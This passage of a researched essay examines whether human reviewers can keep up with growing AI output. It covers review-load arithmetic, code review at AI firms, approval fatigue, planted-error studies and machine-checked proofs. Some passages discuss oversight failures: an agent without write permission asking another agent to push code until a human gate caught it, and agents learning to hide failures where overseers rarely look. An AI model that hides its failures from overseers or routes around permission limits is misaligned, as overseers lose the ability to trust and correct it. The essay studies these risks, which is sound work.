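Lockheed Martin has stated the opposite aim. O.J. Sanchez, who heads its advanced projects division, told TWZ that the October 2025 flight pointed to a future in which pilots of single-seat aircraft direct drones through "simple and intuitive interfaces." Nobody has published a trial comparing one person with two on the same mission with the same drones, so there isn't much evidence for either approach.

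### When the work arrives in a queue

A person who reviews finished outputs doesn't have to keep several machines running, but the same kind of limit applies. Hiroki Naito's *Flow-by-Flow*, which first appeared in August 2026, expresses it as:

V × L ≤ C

V is the number of outputs that need review in a given period, L is the time a reviewer needs to check each one properly, and C is the reviewer time available in that period. The review load is V × L. In the earlier example of 300 items a day, the load was five times C.

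Basic fan-out is a special case of this condition. Six robots on a 12-minute cycle each need help five times an hour, so together they make 30 requests an hour. At two minutes per request, handling them takes the full hour. A seventh robot would raise the workload to 70 minutes per hour, more than one person can handle.

Naito cites evidence from patent examiners that review gets worse when reviewers have less time for each item. Promotions reduce the time examiners get for each application. After a promotion, examiners searched less for earlier inventions and granted more patents, and those patents were on average less likely to be valid.

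Better AI doesn't always reduce the load. Naito divides the time spent on each item into working out what kind of statement it is, judging it, and acting on it. A more accurate system mainly makes the judging easier. If it also encourages people to submit more, the total number of errors can rise. For example, if applications to a regulator triple while better screening halves the error rate, harmful approvals rise by 50%.

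### Why doubling capacity buys 2.6 years

Steady growth quickly uses up extra capacity. Suppose reviewers are fully occupied today and their load grows by 30% a year. After t years the load is 1.3ᵗ times its present size. If the organization doubles its capacity now, reviewers will be fully occupied again when:

1.3ᵗ = 2

t = ln 2 / ln 1.3 = 0.693 / 0.262 ≈ 2.6 years

The result doesn't depend on the size of the organization. Doubling from 10 reviewers to 20 gains the same 2.6 years as doubling from 1,000 to 2,000. The growth rate matters much more, as this table shows.

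| Yearly growth in load | Time bought by doubling capacity | Time bought by ten times the capacity |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 15% | 5.0 years | 16.5 years |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 8.8 years |
| 50% | 1.7 years | 5.7 years |
| 100% | 1.0 year | 3.3 years |

Halving the growth rate from 30% to 15% nearly doubles the time gained from the extra reviewers. Naito therefore prefers limiting submissions, which slows the growth, to hiring alone.

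Continued hiring helps, but an organization that adds the same number of reviewers each year eventually falls behind. If it doubles its capacity and then adds a fifth of that new total every year, its reviewers will be fully occupied again after about five and a half years. To keep up indefinitely, it would have to increase capacity by the same percentage as the load, either by hiring more people each year than the year before or by making each reviewer steadily faster without a loss of quality.

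Naito calls the condition an "uncalibrated hypothesis" about institutions. Nobody has measured L and C across real organizations and shown that review fails when the load passes the limit. The 30% is an example rather than a forecast. Naito considers growth of 10% to 27% a year plausible but not established while people are adopting AI writing tools. Some fields have seen larger jumps. Mathematics submissions to the preprint server arXiv were 33.5% higher in the first eight months of 2026 than in the same months of 2025. Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as in November, so even doubled capacity would not have covered that month.

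The model also applies more narrowly than its simple form suggests. Naito applies it to patent offices, courts and scientific journals, where anyone can submit work, mistakes can do serious harm, and no mechanical test can establish whether a submission is correct. It may not fit a company reviewing its own agents' code, because the company can decide how many agents to run and automated tests can catch some of the errors. The arithmetic of growth still holds there, but the company can slow its agents down when reviewers fall behind, while a patent office has no such control over inventors.

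### How many reviewers would it take?

Even without growth, a company can need many reviewers. Suppose a software company's developers and agents produce 2,500 code changes a day. If a proper review takes 20 minutes and each reviewer has six hours a day for reviews, one person can review 18 changes a day. The company needs 2,500/18, or about 139 reviewers. At 30,000 changes a day, it needs about 1,667.

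The answer depends heavily on how long a proper review takes.

| Time per change | Reviewers for 2,500 changes a day | Reviewers for 30,000 changes a day |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 minutes | 35 | 417 |
| 20 minutes | 139 | 1,667 |
| 60 minutes | 417 | 5,000 |

If the company kept only 139 reviewers as the volume rose to 30,000 changes, they could either spend about 100 seconds on each change or review about 8% of them properly.

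These staffing figures leave almost no slack. A team of 139 can review 2,502 changes a day, only two more than expected. Code changes don't arrive evenly, and after one busy day the team would have no spare time to clear the backlog. Six hours of review is 75% of an eight-hour day, slightly above the 70% mark from the missile experiment. Reducing review time to 70%, or 5.6 hours, would raise the totals to about 149 and 1,786 reviewers.

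The calculation also assumes that any reviewer can check any change. If only 20 people in the company understand its payment system and they receive 500 changes a day, each will have 25 to review but time for only 18 in six hours, even if colleagues elsewhere have nothing to do. A 20-minute review is also useful only if people can find the faults in that time. A company could test this by planting known errors in the queue and counting how many its reviewers catch.

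## What happens when people review AI output

Software companies give the clearest view of how people cope with growing AI output, because their tools record every change, comment and approval. Most of the controlled experiments on whether people notice an AI's mistakes come from medicine. The best evidence on hurried review is older and comes from the US patent office, where examiners were judging people's work rather than AI output.

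### More code than people can read

The daily volumes in the staffing example come from Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude AI models. The company reported merging an average of about 2,500 changes a day into its shared code in May 2026 and more than 30,000 a day by September.

These figures exaggerate the growth, because the first is a monthly average and the second looks like a peak. *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (Willison, 2026) describes the company's chart, which shows about 17,000 merges a day in early September and a high of 30,401 on September 9. Going from 2,500 to 17,000 is still roughly a sevenfold increase in about four months, faster than any company could easily hire reviewers.

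Anthropic merges some code changes without a person reviewing them first. In *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, the company's deputy security chief, Jason Clinton, writes that it reserves human review for regulated or "truly critical" code. Several AI agents check each pull request (a proposed code change). Some codebases always require a person's approval. In others, software can approve changes, and people later audit a sample weighted toward the riskier ones instead of checking each change. Clinton doesn't give the sample size or the share of changes that a person approved, so outsiders can't work out how much of the code anyone read.

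This shift is recent. Anthropic's earlier announcement of its AI reviewer, *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, described approving a pull request as "still a human call."

The team behind Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, keeps its code separately and has published more about its results. In *How the Claude Code team does code review*, Wang (2026) explains that a classifier decides whether a change needs approval from two people, one or none. The team wants most changes to involve at most one person, who can be the author, so a change may be merged without a second person seeing it. From June to September 2026, merged pull requests more than doubled, while the share the team had to revert (undo) fell by more than 40%.

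That is encouraging, but a lower rate may not mean fewer faults. For example, if merges doubled and the revert rate fell by 40%, the number of reverts would rise by 20% (2 × 0.6 = 1.2). Reverts also include only the faults that somebody noticed, and a security hole could go unnoticed for much longer than a broken button.

Wang writes that code review also serves to spread knowledge of the code across the team. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports the Claude Code team's claim that nobody keeps a complete mental model of the codebase. That was probably true of many large projects before AI, but it matters more when people see only the few riskiest changes and must judge them without having read the rest.

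Google DeepMind appears to involve people more often. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), about 88% of Google DeepMind's code changes needed a human to steer or contribute, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Someone who tells an agent what to build has steered the change whether or not they read the result, so this figure doesn't measure how often people review the code.

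### Security flaws waiting for someone to check them

AI output can also create work for people outside the company that produces it. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, in which its models search important software for security flaws. The company reports many of these flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, who are often volunteers. By October 8 the models had found more than 29,000 possible flaws, but people had manually reviewed only about 6,000, according to Anthropic's *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). The company said it was "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate" the findings.

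By November 2 the total had reached 37,966. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports how Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck broke down Anthropic's public list:

| Status | Number |
|---|---:|
| All findings | 37,966 |
| On the public list | 7,349 |
| – duplicates or withdrawn | 2,073 |
| – not yet reported to maintainers | 193 |
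| – reported but not marked as fixed | 4,866 |
| – marked as fixed | 217 |

The list shows fixes for about 4% of the flaws reported to maintainers. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted nearly 12,000 new findings since September but only 15 more fixes.

Not all of the gap is a failure of review, because maintainers also need time to write and test a fix, and many of the reports were recent. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Glasswing* that the public list leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products.

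Some reports don't describe real flaws. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports. By early November he had analyzed 34 and concluded that 19 of those were not vulnerabilities. Anthropic had sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who asked to receive everything. This eased its own shortage of reviewers by passing the checking to the maintainers. We can't judge the accuracy of the other reports from one project, but a maintainer who rejects more than half of the reports he checks may well start to read the next ones less carefully.

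### What reviewers do when the queue grows

The most detailed record of reviewers under a growing load comes from a mid-sized software company that told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal et al., 2026) analyzed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at the company from January 2024 to April 2026. Over that period, the share the company labeled as AI-written rose from almost nothing to about 90%. The company nearly reached its target after ten months.

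The number of pull requests per reviewer about doubled. The added ones were larger, so the amount of code per reviewer probably more than doubled. Automated review soon covered more pull requests than human review, and the remaining human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment.

A silent approval can mean that the reviewer barely looked, or that the automated reviewer had already caught everything worth mentioning. He and colleagues found that reverts and later fixes stayed flat, which is evidence against a collapse in quality. Human review may still have become less careful, because better AI-written code could have made up for weaker checking. The company also had a generous AI budget and a strong interest in the tools, so less enthusiastic firms might have a harder time.

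A much larger study found reviewers becoming more demanding. It used data from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams, and Jellyfish names the Harvard economists Fiona Chen and James Stratton as authors of a preliminary version. Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026) quotes the main results for more than 700 firms. After a firm introduced AI coding agents:

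- pull requests rose by 23%
- the time from submitting a pull request to merging it rose by 49%
- the share of pull requests in which reviewers asked for changes nearly doubled
- comments per pull request rose by 35%
- the share of workers who reviewed code rose by 14%.

If a firm's workforce stayed the same size, its reviewers each had about 8% more pull requests (1.23/1.14 ≈ 1.08), far less than the doubling that He and colleagues found, so they had more room to be thorough. The 49% includes time waiting in a queue, so it doesn't show that people read for longer.

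The rise in comments may come mostly from AI, which wrote 23.3% of all review comments. If the 35% increase includes those comments, and firms had no AI comments before, human comments per pull request rose by only about 3.5% (1.35 × 0.767 ≈ 1.035). On those assumptions, people commented on each pull request about as much as before while handling somewhat more of them.

The firms did not resolve significantly more of the features and issues they were tracking. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, a study of more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub, also found that gains shrank between writing code and shipping it. Three generations of AI tools (autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents) together increased individual code changes by 180%, but the number of projects by only 50%. Slow review is one likely reason, though deciding what to build and launching it also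 take time.

### How often people approve an agent's requests

Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's 2026 engineering post *Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic cited approval fatigue as a reason for automating some of those decisions.

A high approval rate is not itself evidence of fatigue. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 10 of them harmful, and the user rejects 70. A careful user could reject all 10 harmful requests and 60 that were merely unhelpful, while a user who chose the 70 at random would reject fewer than one harmful request on average. Both would have an approval rate of 93%. To detect fatigue, researchers would need to measure whether users reject the right requests and whether they get worse at it as a session goes on, and Anthropic's figure measures neither.

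Another Anthropic study from 2026, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, suggests that people supervise differently as they gain experience. New users let Claude Code act without asking in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns versus 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in. That could be a sensible use of limited attention, although the data don't show whether they stepped in at the right moments.

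People can be much choosier about the code itself. In a 2025 experiment by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, 16 experienced developers worked on projects they knew well and accepted about 44% of the code the AI generated (also mentioned in *Agentic Much?*, 2026). They took 19% longer when they could use AI. Today's tools are far better, so neither figure describes current use, but the experiment shows that experts who know the material and have time to read AI output reject much of it.

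The closest measured parallel to approval fatigue comes from clinics. Jessica Ancker and colleagues (2017) studied how 112 primary care clinicians responded to automatic reminders in patients' electronic records. Each additional reminder in a visit reduced the likelihood of acceptance by about 30%. Clinicians who stop paying attention clear a reminder by dismissing it, whereas a tired user of an agent is more likely to clear a request by approving it, since that lets the work continue.

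Approval steps sometimes work as intended. Clinton describes an agent that investigated incidents at Anthropic and had no permission to change code. After a model upgrade, it asked a second agent that could write code to push a fix. A human review gate caught this. One success is not evidence of how many similar requests people let through, but it shows why companies keep such gates even when most requests are harmless.

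### How many of an AI's mistakes people catch

To measure how well people review, researchers need to know which outputs are wrong, so they often plant the errors themselves. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms using suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. After ten correct suggestions, the radiologists saw 40 more mammograms, and the researchers had deliberately made the suggestion wrong for 12 of them.

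| Radiologist's experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

When the AI's suggestion was wrong, the most experienced radiologists did best, but even they read fewer than half of the mammograms correctly. The three groups performed almost equally well when the suggestion was correct, so a hospital that measured only overall accuracy could miss the difference between them.

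General training in AI doesn't remove the problem. A 2025 trial by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues in Pakistan tested 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Each physician diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT, and half of them received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. The physicians who received the flawed advice averaged 73% accuracy, compared with 85% for the others. The training had covered how to evaluate AI output critically, so they knew such errors could occur.

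The size of the harm depends on how often the AI is wrong. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave 457 American hospital clinicians descriptions of patients with acute breathing failure. Without AI, the clinicians judged the possible causes correctly 73.0% of the time. An ordinary AI model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, and a deliberately biased one lowered it by 11.3. For a clinician who used both models, the gain and the loss would cancel out if the biased model were used in about one case in five (2.9/14.2 ≈ 20%).

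Evidence on AI-written answers and code is more limited. Samia Kabir and colleagues (2024) had 12 programmers compare ChatGPT's answers to programming questions with answers written by people. The programmers overlooked incorrect information in ChatGPT's answers 39% of the time, and said they trusted it partly because of its polished, thorough style. We can't infer today's miss rate from this study because the sample was very small and the model is now several generations old. Modern agents make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones may be harder to find.

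AI help can still improve overall results, even if people accept some of its errors. The strongest example is a Swedish breast-screening trial, MASAI, which randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary screening, where two radiologists read each scan, or to screening supported by AI. In the AI group, the software sent low-risk scans to one radiologist and high-risk scans to two, and marked suspicious areas. Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the other group. It also required 44% fewer readings and did not significantly increase false positives. A follow-up published in 2026 found no increase in cancers that appeared between screenings, which would have suggested missed tumors.

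The MASAI result is consistent with the planted-error experiments. The trial measured the total effect of a good AI system in a well-organized program, whereas Dratsch and colleagues measured what happens when the AI is wrong. Radiologists in the trial may also have accepted some wrong suggestions, but the system as a whole found more cancers.

Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) combined 106 experiments on many kinds of task and found that people working with AI usually do better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to do better than either alone when people were stronger than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger. This weakens the case for review as a safeguard, since AI is becoming stronger than its reviewers at more and more tasks. However, the experiments mostly measured average accuracy, and a reviewer who slightly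 lowers the average could still be worth having if they prevent a few very serious mistakes.

### What hurried review did to patents

None of these experiments changed how much time reviewers had. For that, the best evidence is still the study behind Naito's patent example, by Michael Frakes and Melissa Wasserman. Published in 2017, it is called *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*

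An examiner at the US Patent and Trademark Office decides whether an invention is new and not obvious, mostly by searching for earlier inventions. The office expects examiners to work faster as they rise through the pay grades. An examiner at GS-14, one of the highest grades, gets about half as much time for the same kind of application as one at GS-7. Frakes and Wasserman used these reductions in time as a natural experiment. They followed individual examiners through successive promotions to compare the same person with more and less time.

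After promotions, examiners searched less, granted more patents, and were less likely to reject an application as obvious, a kind of rejection that takes a lot of time to justify. Frakes and Wasserman looked at inventions whose owners had also applied in Europe and Japan, and found that the additional American patents were weaker than average, judged by the decisions of those patent offices. This suggests that examiners weren't granting more patents simply because experience had made them better at recognizing good applications.

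The study doesn't fully isolate the effect of time, because promotion also brings more experience and, at the higher grades, more freedom to decide without a supervisor's signature. But the researchers accounted for experience, and the pattern appeared at several promotions, not only those where supervision changed, so reduced time remains the most likely explanation.

Patent examination resembles the review of AI output in some important ways. Approving is quicker than rejecting, because a rejection needs reasons, and a wrong approval may not cause trouble for years. But these examiners were trained specialists with many hours for each application, so the study can't show how performance falls when a code reviewer's time drops from 20 minutes to 100 seconds. It supports the expectation that hurried reviewers look for less evidence and approve more, but it doesn't give a rate that can be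 applied to AI.

### Does overseeing agents wear down the overseer?

Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue in their August 2026 position paper, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, that reviewers get worse with practice. They conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer." If they are right, practice will not make up for a lack of time and attention.

They extend Bainbridge's argument to AI agents. An overseer needs to understand the work, know what the agent is currently doing, and be able to question it, but gets less practice at all three when the agent does the work. Repeated routine approvals also encourage quick, habitual decisions.

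Developers often treat a user's approval as a sign of success and use it to train or evaluate the next version of an AI system. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training could reward confident summaries and simple-looking plans, which are even easier to approve without checking. An agent that learned which parts of its work its overseer rarely inspects could also hide its failures in those parts.

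Only part of this rests on evidence about people using modern AI. The paper cites developers who say they find supervising coding agents tedious. It also cites a study in which experienced developers trusted an agent's plan to predict what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. The study shows that they took risky shortcuts, but not that overseeing agents had made them worse, which would require measuring the same developers before they began.

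In 2025, Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at MIT recorded the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with neither. The ChatGPT group had the weakest connectivity between brain regions. But nobody in the study oversaw an agent. Lower connectivity may only mean that the ChatGPT group did less of the writing, and it isn't a measure of lasting harm.

The rest of the argument relies on older research on automation, including Bainbridge's work and the studies of complacency. Those findings are good reason to expect the same problem with agents. The claim about the training loop is more speculative, since the paper gives no case in which approvals from tired reviewers measurably made a model harder to oversee.

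Better evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help spot growths that can turn into cancer. In 1,443 examinations done without AI, doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of patients before the clinics introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. This is close to what Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi fear, because a doctor who finds fewer growths without help is also less able to notice the ones AI misses. However, the study was observational, so differences between patients or a heavier workload may explain some of the drop.

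In a survey of technical staff, *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) found that 51% of those who used agents reported a lower mental load because of them, while 31% reported a higher one. This is evidence against the idea that agents exhaust most of their users. It doesn't count against the main argument, because these ratings are as ambiguous as a low NASA-TLX score.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorize, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. The first point is fair, but the second may be too pessimistic, given that experienced Claude Code users interrupted the agent more often than new users did.

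### Which effects researchers have measured

The evidence is strongest for the growing volume of work and people's tendency to accept wrong answers, and weakest for changes that build up in one person over months of supervising agents.

| Effect | Status | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Review load grows faster than the number of reviewers | Measured | Company records |
| People review each item less closely as load grows | Mixed | More silent approvals at one company, more requests for changes across 700 firms |
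| People accept an AI's wrong answers | Measured | Planted-error experiments, mostly in medicine |
| People with AI help do better overall | Measured for some tasks | Breast-screening trial |
| Less time per item leads to worse approvals | Expected for AI | Patent examiners |
| Attention falls with repeated approval requests | Expected for agents | Reminders in clinics |
| Reliance on AI weakens the skills needed to check it | Early evidence | Colonoscopy study |
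| Careless approvals train AI to be harder to oversee | Expected | An argument, with no measured case |

Companies that sell coding agents could test for approval fatigue now. They can record when each request appeared, how long the user took to answer and whether someone later undid the action. If users approve requests of similar difficulty faster late in a session, and people later undo more of those approvals, that would be good evidence of fatigue, which an overall approval rate can't provide.

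## Where the comparison between pilot and reviewer holds and fails

The cockpit record is too pessimistic a guide to reviewers' performance where they have ways of coping that pilots lack, and too optimistic where they lack help that pilots have. Some of it is irrelevant, because code reviewers don't have to turn hard to avoid missiles, and people whose only task is reading don't have an aircraft to keep at altitude. The table gives a judgment on each feature for people who check finished outputs and for people who approve an agent's actions as it works.

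| Feature of the job | Cockpit record applied to finished outputs | Cockpit record applied to live approval |
|---|---|---|
| Limited attention | Carries over | Carries over |
| Dependence on the machine's selection | Carries over | Carries over |
| Access to the raw data | Somewhat too pessimistic | Carries over |
| Pausing and rereading | Too pessimistic | Slightly too pessimistic |
| Sharing the work | Too pessimistic | Carries over |
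| Reversing a decision | Too pessimistic | Slightly too pessimistic |
| Independent evidence | Too optimistic, except where tests or proofs exist | Too optimistic |
| Variety of what the person must judge | Too optimistic | Too optimistic |
| Selection and training | Too optimistic | Too optimistic |
| Expertise to judge the content | Too optimistic | Too optimistic |
| Misreporting by the machine itself | Too optimistic | Too optimistic |
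| Physical strain of flight | Irrelevant | Irrelevant |

### The case for the cockpit

The fused display is the best argument for the comparison. A fighter pilot sees the evidence a machine has selected, can't easily get at what it left out, and has other work to do at the same time. A developer who runs an agent is in much the same position. If the agent's summary mentions no problems, the developer can't tell whether nothing went wrong or the summary left something out, just as a pilot can't tell what an empty patch of the map means. A radiologist who uses AI, by contrast, can also look at the scan.

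*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) lists hidden, delayed and scattered information among the things that weaken monitoring. Sensor fusion and an agent's summary both gather scattered information but risk hiding some of it. People may also find omissions harder to catch than false statements. In *EduPanel* (2026), researchers planted errors in an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, and experts who checked the ratings caught 51% of the false positives but only 40% of the false negatives.

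A reviewer can usually open the full log, which the pilot can't do in flight. But if an agent took 400 actions and each takes 15 seconds to read, the log would take 100 minutes to read, while the summary might take two. Most reviewers will read the summary and open the log only if something looks odd, so when nothing in the summary looks odd, they are in about as bad a position as the pilot.

### What reviewers can do that pilots can't

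Someone reviewing a finished report can stop, reread a paragraph, look something up or come back tomorrow. Gaube and colleagues distinguish time-critical oversight, such as supervising a self-driving car, from deliberative oversight, such as reviewing a medical or judicial decision. Air combat is among the most time-critical kinds of work, so results that depend on its pace understate how well people can do deliberative review.

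Live approval falls in between, because an agent that has stopped to ask permission will wait but may soon stop again. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the median turn in Claude Code, meaning the time the agent works before it stops, lasts about 45 seconds. If a user needs 60 seconds to check each turn properly, the fan-out formula gives 45/60 + 1 = 1.75, so the user can supervise only one agent, and that agent would be idle 57% of the time. A user who wants the job done will be tempted to check faster. This is only an illustration, since many turns end because the work is finished rather than because the agent needs approval, but it shows how time pressure can return without a deadline.

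Long turns cause a different problem, because a person who returns after one has a lot to catch up on. About one turn in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes. Anthropic also found some form of human involvement in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. If so, people look least closely at the work that is hardest to get right. However, the analysis relied on Claude's classifications, and Anthropic couldn't see checks that its customers made elsewhere. Many deployed agents also still work in short stretches. In the survey by Pan and colleagues cited in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, 68% of systems ran for at most ten steps before someone intervened.

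People who audit finished work can check a sample of it, but when reviewers approve actions live, any action they skip goes ahead unchecked.

Reviewers can also divide work among colleagues, which a pilot alone in a cockpit can't do. This helps when there are too many items for one person and each reviewer takes different ones. Asking two people to check the same item helps less than it seems to. When Gaube and colleagues analyzed a hiring system with two designated overseers, they found a risk that each would leave the responsibility to the other.

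Suppose one careful reviewer catches 80% of bad outputs. Two equally careful reviewers working independently would together miss only 4% (0.2 × 0.2). If each relaxes and catches only half, they miss 25%, which is worse than the 20% one careful reviewer misses. The pair does better than one careful reviewer only if each catches more than about 55%. Live approval is harder to share, because a second person has to learn what the agent has been doing before their opinion is useful.

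A developer can undo most changes to code, but a pilot can't undo a missile strike. Only 0.8% of the agent actions in Anthropic's sample appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, though, an organization whose agents take 10,000 actions a day would still have about 80 irreversible ones. Somebody also has to notice a mistake before they can reverse it, so being able to reverse a decision helps most when people discover errors quickly. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers, warns that an agent may finish an action before the monitoring software raises a concern, and that stopping the agent doesn't undo what it has done.

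### What pilots have that reviewers lack

A track refers to a physical object. If a pilot doubts a track, another sensor may be able to check whether an aircraft is there. The F-35's false tracks were a serious fault, but testers could establish that they were false. If an AI system drafts a plan to reorganize a hospital, no instrument can show a reviewer whether the plan is right. The hospital might find out a year later, or never, because nobody can observe what would have happened under a different plan.

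Many organizations use a second AI model to check the first, much as a fighter checks one sensor against another. A fault in a radar rarely produces the same error in an infrared sensor, but two language models may share errors because they learned from much the same text. Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026) argue in *Managing Verification Debt* that agreement among agents isn't independent evidence when the agents rely on the same sources, methods or earlier outputs. Sensor fusion has the same problem when a wingman's computer sends a jet's own estimate back to it as if it were new data.

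Two checkers who each miss 10% of errors will together miss 1% if their misses are unrelated, but still 10% if they have the same blind spots, even though the work now has two approvals. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) gives a reason to take shared blind spots seriously. An advanced model used as a judge agreed with expert consensus much less than a version calibrated to the experts' judgments, and repeatedly rewriting its instructions didn't close the gap. A second model can still find real errors, and a reviewer can confirm many of them once they have been pointed out, so the model's objections are stronger evidence than its approval.

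The pilot also has only a small set of symbols to learn. A red diamond means a foe wherever it appears, and a pilot who has seen thousands of them can read one at a glance. A reviewer may get a database query, then a contract clause, then a market forecast, each of which can be wrong in its own way. The cockpit studies measured how people cope with more items of the same kind, so we can learn little from them about how much switching between kinds hurts performance. People searching for rare targets miss the rarest kinds most often, so this variety probably makes reviewing harder than the pilots' results suggest.

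Air forces select pilots carefully, train them for years and test them regularly, whereas anyone who installs an AI agent immediately becomes its overseer. The cockpit record therefore overstates how well people will oversee AI agents, though perhaps by less than one might expect. Training only helps if it teaches the right thing; the Patriot crews, for example, had trained extensively and had learned to trust the system's labels.

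### When more time doesn't help

The time a proper check takes, L, depends on who is checking, although the calculations of review load treat it as fixed. According to Celik and Al-Hashimi, an expert may need only minutes to assess a claim that would take a novice days, or that a researcher from another field could not assess at all. More time helps the novice, but no realistic value of L is large enough for the outsider. Hiring ten more people with the outsider's background therefore adds no oversight bandwidth for that item, even though they would still sign the approvals.

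*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested people in roughly this position. It gave 192 online participants difficult two-choice questions on surgery, contract law, the law of evidence and Lojban, an invented language. Alone, participants got 55% right, little better than guessing. After questioning GPT-4, which they knew to be right most of the time, they got 71% right. GPT-4 alone got 75%. The model helped participants a great deal, but their review of its answers lowered accuracy on average, because they rejected more correct answers than wrong ones.

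Participants in that experiment spent a median of seven minutes on each question and couldn't consult other sources. In a second experiment, 106 freelancers saw GPT-4's answers and then researched each question online for about 20 minutes. After the research, they were more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones. A manager who saw only the time spent and the reported confidence would have concluded that the review was going well.

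People without expertise can sometimes correct a model's errors. In the first experiment, participants gave the correct answer in 72 cases where the model's original answer was wrong, and in 40 of those they got there by drawing out contradictory information, probing the model in different ways, or both. Participants who first read arguments for both possible answers also did better when the model was wrong. But twenty minutes is far from unlimited time, and today's models are much stronger than GPT-4. They make fewer errors, but the errors they do make are probably harder for an outsider to find. Recchia and colleagues also reexamined an earlier, more optimistic study and found that its participants had probably done well partly because they knew things the model didn't, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

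Expertise isn't enough by itself. The experts in *EduPanel* caught 44% of planted errors overall and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. The formula for sensitivity gives:

d′ = z(0.44) − z(0.10) = −0.15 + 1.28 ≈ 1.13

The earlier example of why most flags are wrong assumed a reviewer with a d′ of 2.49, more than twice as high. That assumption now looks generous, at least for work like rating a lesson, where people often disagree about what is correct.

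### What a proof checker changes

Mathematics provides the clearest exception. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof, made with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof consisted of about 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks every logical step. Torres (2026) notes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that there was no version for people to read, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. At two minutes a page for eight hours a day, reading one would take nearly three years without a day off, and no single mathematician knows all the fields involved.

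People nevertheless confirmed the proof within about a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks:

- experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics
- dozens of people compiled the code without errors
- two independent tools confirmed that the code proved exactly that statement
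- several proof checkers, some by outside contributors in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) recorded that all 175,187 modules compiled and that one of the independently written checkers verified the full proof in about 28 minutes. These checkers are much closer to a second sensor than a second language model is, because they apply fixed rules, different people wrote them, and two of them come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof.

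With the checkers, people only have to judge whether the formal statement means what they think it means. Lean checks proofs but not statements (*From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs*, 2026), so a flawless proof of the wrong theorem will pass. *LeanReviewBench* (Qiu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI manuscript about a geometric object that has to be two-dimensional. The Lean version leaves out that requirement, as its documentation acknowledges.

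An expert still has to check that formal statements match their source, but software can make this task much smaller. In one project on Brownian motion, the random movement of particles in a fluid, the main theorem depended on 227 definitions and results, and software reduced the number someone had to read to 14. Qiu and colleagues tested six language models on whether a formal statement matched its source, and the best was right in 83% of 197 cases, so people can't yet leave the comparison to a model.

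The Riemann hypothesis was an easy case in this respect because its statement is short, famous and already in Mathlib, whereas new results bring new statements. In October 2026, OpenAI released more than 700 AI-generated mathematical manuscripts on 372 families of problems, and Celik and Al-Hashimi note that some entries were later revised or withdrawn. Even if machines check the proofs, mathematicians still have to compare hundreds of statements and, separately, understand arguments that nobody has explained to them.

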